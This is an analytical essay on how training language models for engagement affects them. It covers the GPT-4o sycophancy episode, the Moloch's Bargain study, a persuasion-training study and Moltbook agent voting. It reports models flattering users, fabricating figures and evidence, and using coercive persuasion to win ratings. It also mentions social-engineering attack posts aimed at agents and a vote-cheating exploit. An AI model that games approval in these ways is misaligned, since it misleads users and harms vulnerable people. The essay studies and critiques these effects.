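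OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

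An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while thumbs ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

honest reply: 0.7 + 0.4w

flattering reply: 0.5 + 0.8w

The flattering reply wins when w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0.3, a 50% increase takes it to 0.45, and the honest reply still wins. A second 50% increase takes it to 0.675, and the flattering reply wins. Testing each increase separately, starting from 0.3, would show the honest reply winning both times.

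OpenAI has been cautious about how much to blame the ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

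The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate their effect. That would require comparing the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, and OpenAI describes no such comparison. Williams and colleagues did train chatbots on ratings alone, but those ratings came from simulated users.

### What testers noticed before release

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release, including benchmarks and a live test on a small number of users that tracked thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called this version HH. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

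Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the live test had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

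On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the damage. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from March, was also too agreeable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company still kept the March version as the default to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

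The *Times* reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for crises that lasted weeks or months. Those longer cases raise questions about the versions before and after it. Doctors still disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises and how far these people would have become ill anyway.

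After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

### Where the measurements stopped

The table compares the reward in each case with the results the company collected.

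| | The training reward included | The live test tracked | Not measured or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Predicted hearts, helpfulness, safety | Hearts, use of "bye" | Return visits, factual accuracy, sycophancy |
| AdLlama | Predicted clicks | Clicks, views, ads and variations created | Accuracy of the ads, purchases |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings and several other signals | Thumbs ratings, choices between replies, usage | Sycophancy |

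In all three cases, the live test mainly measured something close to what the model had been trained to increase. Such a test can show that the training worked on real people, which is useful when the reward comes from an imperfect prediction. But it can't show whether the extra hearts, clicks or thumbs-ups came from better replies or from tricks, because both raise the count.

People found most of the known problems by reading what the models wrote. Han and colleagues found the needless farewells by looking through conversations, and counted the word "bye" to see how common they were. Jiang and colleagues saw AdLlama's text deteriorate while its score was still rising. At OpenAI, people who had spent time with the model had doubts that the numbers didn't reflect. But reading is slow, and a reader can miss a model that behaves badly with only a few users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots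 did. Reading also doesn't help if the company trusts the numbers over what readers notice.

### Return visits and user signals

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. It also says that the company pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because that shows that ChatGPT is useful. The post introduces reminders to take a break and says that OpenAI has changed how it uses feedback, but doesn't describe the change.

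Return visits depend on more than a single pleasing reply, but they are still an engagement signal. Users returned to HH more than to its rivals, so this measure would have counted in its favour. It may also be a poor measure of how people are doing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked another 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, it would be a mistake to count their visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

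GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less than GPT-4o and handled mental health problems better, but some users found it cold and missed the old model. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

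In early December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The article describes how OpenAI had used such signals for GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, the company showed ChatGPT users pairs of replies and asked which they preferred, then trained the model on a summary of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

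Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. One person who worked on the model also described a "'wow' bump" in daily use. Some of this was probably a real improvement, since a clear and friendly answer is better than a stiff one with the same facts. But staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Altman's memo gave the top of the LM Arena rankings as an example of where OpenAI should be.

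The company told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too influential, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. It hasn't said how much weight it now gives user feedback, so outsiders can't judge whether the balance has changed enough.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that many of them protested. For these users, strong approval and possible dependence are hard to tell apart in the data.

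Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried known risks. Some of the harm, Krueger said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Krueger had tested OpenAI's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbingly detailed guidance. At the time, staff were debating whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, keep using the company's models. Some thought it too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose.

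Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to care about engagement. Altman once called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. In 2026 OpenAI began charging some of ChatGPT's advertisers for each click, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to bring in ad revenue. AdLlama shows that training a language model on clicks is practical. Charging by the click doesn't by itself change ChatGPT's answers, but it could if OpenAI used ad revenue as a reward or to choose which version of the model to release.

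## Language models trained to win an audience

Meta and OpenAI each tuned a product to please its own users, but sellers, political candidates and influencers have to compete for an audience. El and Zou tested what language models learn when they are trained to win that competition. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, first appeared in October 2025 and is on the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They use the phrase to mean "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment", where alignment means staying truthful and safe.

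### Two messages and 20 simulated readers

The experiment has three tasks. In the sales task, a model reads the Amazon description of an electronics product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it reads the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and writes a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it reads a news article and writes a post meant to get as many likes as possible. All three prompts also include an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task has 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

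The language model GPT-4o-mini plays all 20 personas in the simulated audience. Each persona reads two messages, writes down its thoughts about them and picks one to buy, vote for or like. The personas come from a dataset of character profiles that includes people from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

This audience sees the two messages but not the product description, biography or article they are based on. It can't check claims, so an invented detail loses votes only if it sounds wrong. It also has to pick one of the messages, even if it likes neither.

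El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same source, a, and the audience votes. The model then learns to imitate the majority's choice, m_y, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. Training minimises

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_y | a)]

where π(m_y | a) is the probability that the model gives to the winning text. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write such a text. A win by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as a win by 20 to 0.

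The other method, text feedback, adds a task. The model also learns to predict what each reader wrote about the two messages:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here t₁ to t₂₀ are the readers' comments, and λ sets how much predicting them matters. With λ at 1, each of the 20 comments has the same weight as the winning message. The comments are meant to add detail to the vote, which records only which pitch won. For example, a reader may write that the price was persuasive and the opening was dull.

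### What the headline percentages mean

El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version and counted how often the audience preferred the trained one. They report the result as the difference from 50%. Their "7.5% engagement boost" therefore means that the trained model won about 57.5% of comparisons, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes.

They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, check every test message for five kinds of harm. The next table gives the increases from the paper's abstract and the rates they are based on. The last column converts the rates into approximate message counts.

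| What the detector looked for | Model and method | Before | After | Relative rise | Messages in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% | 23 to 27 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% | 58 to 71 |
| Populist wording in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% | 273 to 307 |
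| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 17 to 49 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% | 16 to 19 |

Disinformation rose 188.6%, nearly tripling, but 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check. The 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

The abstract also pairs some figures misleadingly. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with harms measured in Qwen, whose own gain was 2.4%. Only the social media figures all come from the same model trained in the same way.

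By a rough calculation that treats each message as an independent draw, the jump from 17 to 49 posts is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The two election increases are between one and two standard errors, and the rise from 23 to 27 pitches is about half of one. Matching messages about the same source might make the comparison more sensitive. The paper's standard deviations measure only variation across three runs of the detector on each model's output, not variation across repeated training runs.

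### Where the harm fell

Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell after training. The detector flagged 7.78% of posts before training (about 80 in 1,024), 6.64% after rejection fine-tuning and 5.53% (about 57) after text feedback, while the audience liked Llama's posts more than before. The fall to 5.53% is about two standard errors, so it is less certain than Qwen's rise but better supported than the increase in sales misrepresentation. But posts encouraging unsafe acts rose from about 10 to 14.

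El and Zou report that disinformation on social media rose by 71.1% on average across both models and both methods. Qwen's increases weigh heavily in that average because Qwen started from a low rate. Averaging the rates themselves gives 4.72% before training and 5.23% after, a rise of about 11%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. They drew these traits at random, so this audience isn't a sample of any real population either. The table shows the average relative change in each measure for the two audiences.

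| | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist wording in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Even the 9.2% average relative increase comes from a single case, Qwen with text feedback, where disinformation rose by 77.4%. It fell in the other three cases. The average rate of disinformation barely changed, from 4.28% before training to 4.31% after.

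The models also became more popular with this audience, in most cases by more than with the first one. Llama won 55 to 56% of its social media comparisons while its disinformation fell. Qwen's sales pitches gained half a point or less with the biographical audience, yet the number containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to between 13 and 15. Gains in popularity and losses in truthfulness can therefore each occur without the other.

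El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing and populist language appeal to most kinds of people, while invented figures or dares may work only on readers with a particular outlook. A biography would include that outlook, but a demographic profile would not. They haven't tested this explanation. They also argue that performance and harm rise together, with a strong positive correlation in eight of ten cases, but each correlation rests on at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each training method.

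### What the detectors count

The detector labels a message as disinformation if it contains numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from the source, whether or not the falsehood is deliberate. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. Qwen or Llama (it's unclear from the paper which) gave no figure before training, gave the correct one after rejection fine-tuning and wrote 80 after text feedback. The detector correctly flags the last post, but it would miss a post that blamed the wrong group for the attack if the numbers were correct.

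Judging by that example, training may also have taught the models to use more numbers, both true and false, because readers like specific details. If so, part of the increase in disinformation would come from the models having more chances to make a mistake. Counting the correct figures as well would show whether the models had become less accurate or just more specific.

The populism detector looks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". El and Zou treat such phrases as harmful because they oversimplify issues and divide people, but accept that populism can express genuine public feeling. The misrepresentation detector uses terms from US consumer law to check whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive business conduct. This only indirectly tests whether the pitch contains an invented feature, such as the "silicone" that one trained model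 added to its description of a watch case.

People labelled 20 examples to check each detector. The detectors agreed with them on 18 of the 20 in every category except unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten harmful examples. These are good results, but the test is too small for the use El and Zou make of it. Ten honest examples are too few to tell whether a detector wrongly flags 0%, 1% or 5% of honest posts. If the rate were 1%, about 10 of the 17 posts flagged before Qwen's training would be mistakes. A constant error rate would not create an increase in flagged posts, but the rate could change if the trained model wrote in a different style.

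### The test on people

Simulated readers may reward things that real ones don't, so El and Zou also recruited 40 people online and showed them pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. Two people failed an attention check. The other 38 judged 49 pairs and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

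El and Zou calculate that a result like this would occur by chance less than once in 6,000 tries. Their calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made many of them, and about 19 were made on each pair of pitches. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, though the trained pitches were probably more appealing.

The test didn't cover elections or social media, where the paper's abstract reports the largest harms. It also didn't test whether people reward deception, because participants saw two pitches without the original product description and could not tell which details were invented. Only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were flagged as misrepresentation, or one or two in a set of 49, so people must mostly have preferred the new pitches for other reasons, such as livelier writing.

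The same arithmetic applies to Qwen's social media posts. Training added about 32 posts with invented numbers. Even if each of these had won every comparison instead of half, the model's win rate would have risen by only about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the measured disinformation, so a developer might be able to remove the invented numbers and keep most of the appeal. However, kinds of distortion that the detectors don't cover may have contributed to the gain.

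### The block on election content

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models through an online service. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, the service flagged the job as unsafe and refused it, but it accepted the sales and social media jobs. The trained GPT-4o-mini won up to 58% of its comparisons in sales, but the paper gives no detector results for the model.

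The block shows that a company can stop this sort of training when it happens on the company's own computers and the company recognises the subject. The block didn't affect the main experiment, because anyone can download Qwen or Llama and train them on campaign speeches. El and Zou's training runs each took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

### Competition or preference training?

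During training, both messages in each pair come from the same model, and no rival responds to it. A writer who produces two drafts and keeps the one friends prefer learns in the same way. Meta's AdLlama also learned from pairs of ads, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies. The experiment therefore shows an effect of training on an audience's preferences, but doesn't isolate what competition adds.

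Separating them would take at least two more experiments. One experiment could train a copy of each model on a randomly chosen draft instead of the winning one, to show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. Another could train two models against each other for many rounds, so that each had to respond to the other's latest tricks.

A study from October 2026 suggests that harm can arise with no rival at all. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a single model plays the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It has three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. Its reward is essentially

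juror's final belief in conviction − juror's initial belief

with a small bonus for writing in the right format. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to identify than in an open debate.

After 100 training steps, the prosecutor was far more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who started out 10% convinced, the larger of the two main models raised belief by 37 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Training also increased coercive language, such as urging the juror to update their belief. The models also made up more claims in two tasks they hadn't trained on, showing a house and giving nutrition advice.

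The smaller model used invented evidence in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a stubborn one. In this setting, a hard-to-persuade audience added to the pressure that competition is supposed to create.

Invented evidence, coercion and logical argument were all among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication was not deliberate, because the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on. When trained to recognise fabrications, they became almost perfect at it but continued to fabricate. Penalising each forbidden tactic worked better and reduced the number of these tactics the models used by more than half. However, it was less effective against distortion than against coercion, and the models gained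 much less persuasive power. One weakness of the study is that the same language model played the juror and identified the forbidden tactics.

Other studies of competition without this kind of training have had mixed results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing trading agents as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although nobody had trained the agents to win or prompted them to deceive. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, and those that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), market selection alone changed a population of agents that received no feedback and were not told what the market rewarded. None of these studies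 repeats the experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*.

### A game between creators

The game in *Clickbait vs. Quality* shows what competition could add in theory. Immorlica and colleagues imagine two or more creators who each make one post, without knowing what the others will make. Each post mixes quality with tricks, and in the paper's simplest example

engagement score = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

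benefit to the reader = quality − tricks/t + α

Here γ is again the cost of a unit of tricks, not a discount factor. The reader's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is what the reader would get from a post that took no effort.

A reader then arrives, and the platform removes any post that would leave this reader worse off than not reading. It shows the remaining post with the highest engagement score. That post's creator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all of them have already incurred their costs. The game resembles an auction in which the losers also pay their bids.

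The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no creator can gain by changing only their own. A creator who always made the same post would lose to a rival who did slightly more, so in equilibrium creators vary their effort at random. Creators use tricks because they raise a post's score with little effort. When the tricks would drive readers away, creators add just enough quality to keep them. A post with more tricks therefore needs more quality, so the two rise together. If tricks were mainly a substitute for quality, one might expect quality to fall as tricks increased.

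Suppose there are two creators, every reader has a tolerance of 1 and α is 0.5. The paper's formulas then give these averages for the post that the reader sees:

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with tricks costing 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| By engagement, with tricks costing 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
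| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A creator with no rivals would be shown to readers anyway, so it would put no effort into quality or tricks. Competition for engagement makes creators work on both, but readers gain almost nothing because the tricks cancel out the benefit of the extra quality. Readers would be better off with randomly chosen posts that took no effort to make.

The second row implies that making tricks harder lowers the quality of what people read, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, so that creators don't have to work out how to exploit it. They cite Twitter's 2023 release of its algorithm as an example. In this model, though, readers are no better off when tricks are easier.

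More rivals don't necessarily make things worse, because each creator has a smaller chance of winning and so puts in less effort. With ten creators and tricks that take 0.1 in effort, the winning post would have average quality of about 0.43 and tricks of about 0.93, which would still leave readers with almost nothing.

These results depend on the readers. Ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality if all readers have the same tolerance, but it can produce less if their tolerances differ widely, because each creator then aims at a small group and has little reason to invest. In another version of the model, based on time spent watching videos, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of readers in which ranking by engagement serves readers better than choosing at random.

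The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues support the link between quality and tricks with a weak correlation between favourites and anger on Twitter. But they use favourites to measure quality, and favourites are an engagement signal that tricks can raise.

The model also assumes that readers can judge a post before deciding whether to read it. That is reasonable for an insulting headline but not for a death toll that a language model has changed from 78 to 80. If readers can't see a trick, they won't leave because of it, and creators don't have to make up for it with quality. El and Zou's simulated readers could neither check the facts nor leave, so their experiment lacks the game's only limit on tricks. El and Zou point out that real users may know when a claim is false and punish it.

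### Likes on Brazilian climate videos

An audience's opinions can also limit how much a model gains by misleading them. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* drew on about 227,000 Portuguese-language videos and 2.8 million comments from 2019 to 2025. Videos with moral or emotional appeals tended to get more likes relative to their views, while those that cited authorities or used logical argument tended to get fewer. The differences were small, and moral appeals were associated with about 2% more likes.

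The researchers then trained versions of Llama-3-8B on different sets of comments. One model learned from the most popular tenth, and a control learned from random comments. *Moloch's Bargain* lacks this kind of comparison. The first model's estimated likes were more than three times the control's. Both training sets consisted of emotional comments, so the gap can't be due to one set being emotional and the other not.

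The researchers estimated a new comment's likes by using the like count of the most similar real comment. This works less well for the popular model, whose comments resembled real ones less closely than the control's did. The method also does not account for when a comment appeared or who wrote it, both of which can affect its likes.

Three further models learned from comments that accepted climate change, denied it or denied it in extreme terms. Their estimated likes were:

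| Trained on | Most similar comment | Average of the five most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of climate change | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Denial | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| Extreme denial | 2.37 | 2.83 |

The paper warns that the extreme model could produce "highly engaging" comments, and it scored higher than the model trained on ordinary denial. But both scored lower than the model that accepted climate change, however many similar comments the researchers used. Rewarding a model with likes from this audience would therefore have favored accepting climate science over denying it. The order might reverse on a channel whose viewers already reject climate science, because likes measure how much an audience agrees with a comment, not whether the comment is accurate.

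## Upvotes among AI agents on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, AI agents write, read and vote on posts, whereas the audience for El and Zou's models could only read and vote. Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, and the rules allow people only to watch. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 149 agents on 30 January and more than 27,000 by 5 February.

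Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March and moved its team into the company's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running. Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Many agents don't stay long. *Form Without Function*, which covers the site's first 40 days, found that 93% of the agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before that period ended.

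### How agents read, post and vote

The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and carries out tasks there. An owner adds Moltbook by installing a "skill", a text file of instructions. The instructions include visiting the site, at first every few hours and from 5 February every 30 minutes. On each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It checks the feed and may comment or write a post. To register, an agent sends the site one request, and its owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

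Owners also write their own files, including one that describes the agent's personality and beliefs and another that holds what it should remember between sessions (10a Labs, *When Agents Talk*, 2026).

Feeds rank posts by score (upvotes minus downvotes), and votes also count towards an account's karma. But agents seldom vote. According to *Form Without Function*, 54% of posts and 97% of comments have no upvotes. Until March, the site's instructions recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist included commenting but not upvoting, so a post could collect thousands of comments and hardly any votes. Garcia and colleagues found that upvotes grow more slowly than the number of comments in a discussion, unlike in human communities.

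### How an upvote could reach an agent

Moltbook doesn't train the language models behind the agents, so an upvote doesn't change their weights. It could still influence the agents' behavior in other ways.

An agent might notice which posts score well and write similar ones. But to learn from the votes on its own posts, it would have to look back at them, and the checklist didn't include that step until March. About 91% of authors never commented on any of their own posts. An agent could also record its scores in its memory file, but none of these studies reports how many do.

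Ranking seems to give popular posts little extra influence over other agents, because agents mostly respond to new posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined about 68,000 cases in which one agent commented on another's post for the first time. In 86% of them the post had fewer than 10 upvotes at the time, and in about 0.5% it had 100 or more.

The remaining way for votes to change an agent's behaviour is through its owner. An owner who sees that posts about consciousness get many upvotes can rewrite the agent's personality file or start more agents like it. The agent's behaviour would then follow the votes only because the owner had decided that it should.

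### Posting after a success

*MoltNet* offers the most direct evidence that agents respond to upvotes. It covers the site's first month, with 148,335 agents, about 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments. The researchers found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated

r = posts after the most upvoted post ÷ all of the agent's posts

An r above 0.5 was taken as a sign that the votes had made the agent more active. Among roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma, r averaged about 0.6 for those with the most karma and fell to about 0.35 for those with a karma of 5. Below a karma of 5, r varied too much to show a trend.

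By the researchers' own standard, then, agents in the middle of the ranking posted less after their best post. But 0.5 is a poor benchmark for agents that have posted only a few times. If the best post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected value is

r = (n − 1) / 2n

This is 0.33 for an agent with three posts, 0.43 for one with seven (the site average) and almost 0.5 for one with a hundred. If agents with little karma tend to have few posts, r will rise with karma even when votes have no effect.

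This doesn't explain values of 0.6, but the site's history might. When Moltbook increased the frequency of visits on 5 February, the number of new posts rose sharply and the share that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Agents that had joined earlier probably had their best chance of attracting attention in the first few days, before they had done most of their posting. An agent that posts once a day for ten days and has its greatest success on day four gets an r of 0.6 without changing its pace. Comparing posts per day before and after the success would have been a better test.

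### Drift from the stated persona

*MoltNet* also tested whether agents changed what they wrote about. The researchers took 9,214 agents that had a persona description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts, including one with a positive score. A program converted each description and each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts a and b is then

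sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

After their most upvoted post, 71% of the agents wrote posts that were less similar to their personas. Average similarity fell by about a quarter, from 0.345 to 0.256, and agents with higher-scoring posts were more likely to drift. The researchers conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identity.

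Other figures in the paper make that conclusion doubtful:

| Content compared with a persona | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Posts before the agent's most upvoted post | 0.345 |
| Posts after it | 0.256 |
| Posts and comments on an agent's first day | 0.509 |
| Posts and comments over its first seven days | 0.476 |
| Posts and comments matched with a random agent's persona (median) | 0.491 |

The third and fourth rows cover agents that were active for at least a week, regardless of the votes they received. Their content also moved away from their personas. The seven-day figure includes the first day's posts, so it understates how far they had moved by the end. Some of the drop after a popular post is therefore what one would expect from any agent over time, but the rows are too different to show how much.

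The last row shows that most agents had hardly been following their personas in the first place, so there was little for upvotes to pull them away from. Even before their most upvoted post, the 9,214 agents' posts were less similar to their own personas than typical content is to a stranger's. The researchers set a similarity threshold that only 5% of random pairings of posts and personas exceed, and 5.8% of posts exceeded it when paired with their real author's persona.

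Token-minting posts could account for much of the drop. These are short lines of code that agents used to claim cryptocurrency-like tokens, such as CLAW, through a trading system named mbc-20. They made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February, when agents published more than 356,000 of them. A line of code is unlikely to resemble an agent's persona. It is also unlikely to be the agent's most upvoted post, since the most widely copied minting post in Zhang and colleagues' data had an average score of 1.3. If an agent wrote ordinary posts at first and took up minting later, its most upvoted post would usually be an early one, and its later posts would be less similar to its persona whether or not the votes had affected it.

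With invented numbers, this change alone can reproduce the result. Suppose ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.36 and minting posts 0.10, and that minting rises from 5% of an agent's posts before its most upvoted one to 40% afterwards:

before: 0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.347

after: 0.60 × 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.256

*MoltNet* doesn't report the drift with minting posts excluded, which would be an easy check. A stronger test would give extra votes to some posts at random. In a 2013 experiment on a site with human users, cited in *Form Without Function*, one such upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. None of these Moltbook studies assigned votes at random, though other researchers have tested popularity cues in simulated networks.

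### Do harmful posts earn more votes?

Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from the first nine days for signs of attacks on other agents. Most of the attacks were attempts to make agents send commands to other software or to talk them into breaking their rules (social engineering). Attack posts scored 309.3 on average, compared with 51.3 for other posts. The researchers conclude that attack posts receive six times the engagement and that the ranking system amplifies them.

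A few posts may account for that difference. The four highest scores on the site ranged from 585,886 to 730,718, and Zhang and colleagues class all four posts as social engineering. One was titled "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains". The averages in the paper imply that all posts together had about 8.5 million points, of which about 5,600 attack posts had 1.74 million. The top four posts total 2.77 million, so the attack category can't include them all. If it includes two, the remaining attack posts averaged between 50 and 78 points, close to the average for ordinary posts.

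The scores of those four posts are also hard to believe. The highest is about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Another post, "The Scoreboard is Fake", explained how to cheat the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, and included working code. *Form Without Function* covers a much longer period and 1.3 million posts, yet its highest-scoring post has 7,858 upvotes and all its posts together have about 3.2 million. Moltbook had presumably deleted the inflated posts or corrected their scores before that data was collected.

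Three of the four posts came from accounts that Li links to a bot farm. Together with a fourth account, they wrote 32% of all comments on the site, nearly all on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than most accounts' and Li accepts that there could have been several operators. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence that agents prefer harmful posts, and may mainly show that somebody exploited a fault in the vote count.

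Attack posts also drew more comments, averaging 8.0 compared with 3.8. That result depends less on the vote count, but "The Scoreboard is Fake" alone had nearly 10,000 of the roughly 45,000 comments. About 7.5% of responses to attacks warned about the post or reported it, 4.9% complied with it, and 17% discussed it as philosophy.

*Form Without Function* approaches harm through authors. It labels 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and the ten most prolific authors of such content wrote a fifth of it. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which the paper treats as a sign that votes fail to penalise unsafe behaviour. But hardly anyone on Moltbook gets downvotes:

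| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Upvotes per downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most prolific harmful authors | 80,291 | 218 | 368 |
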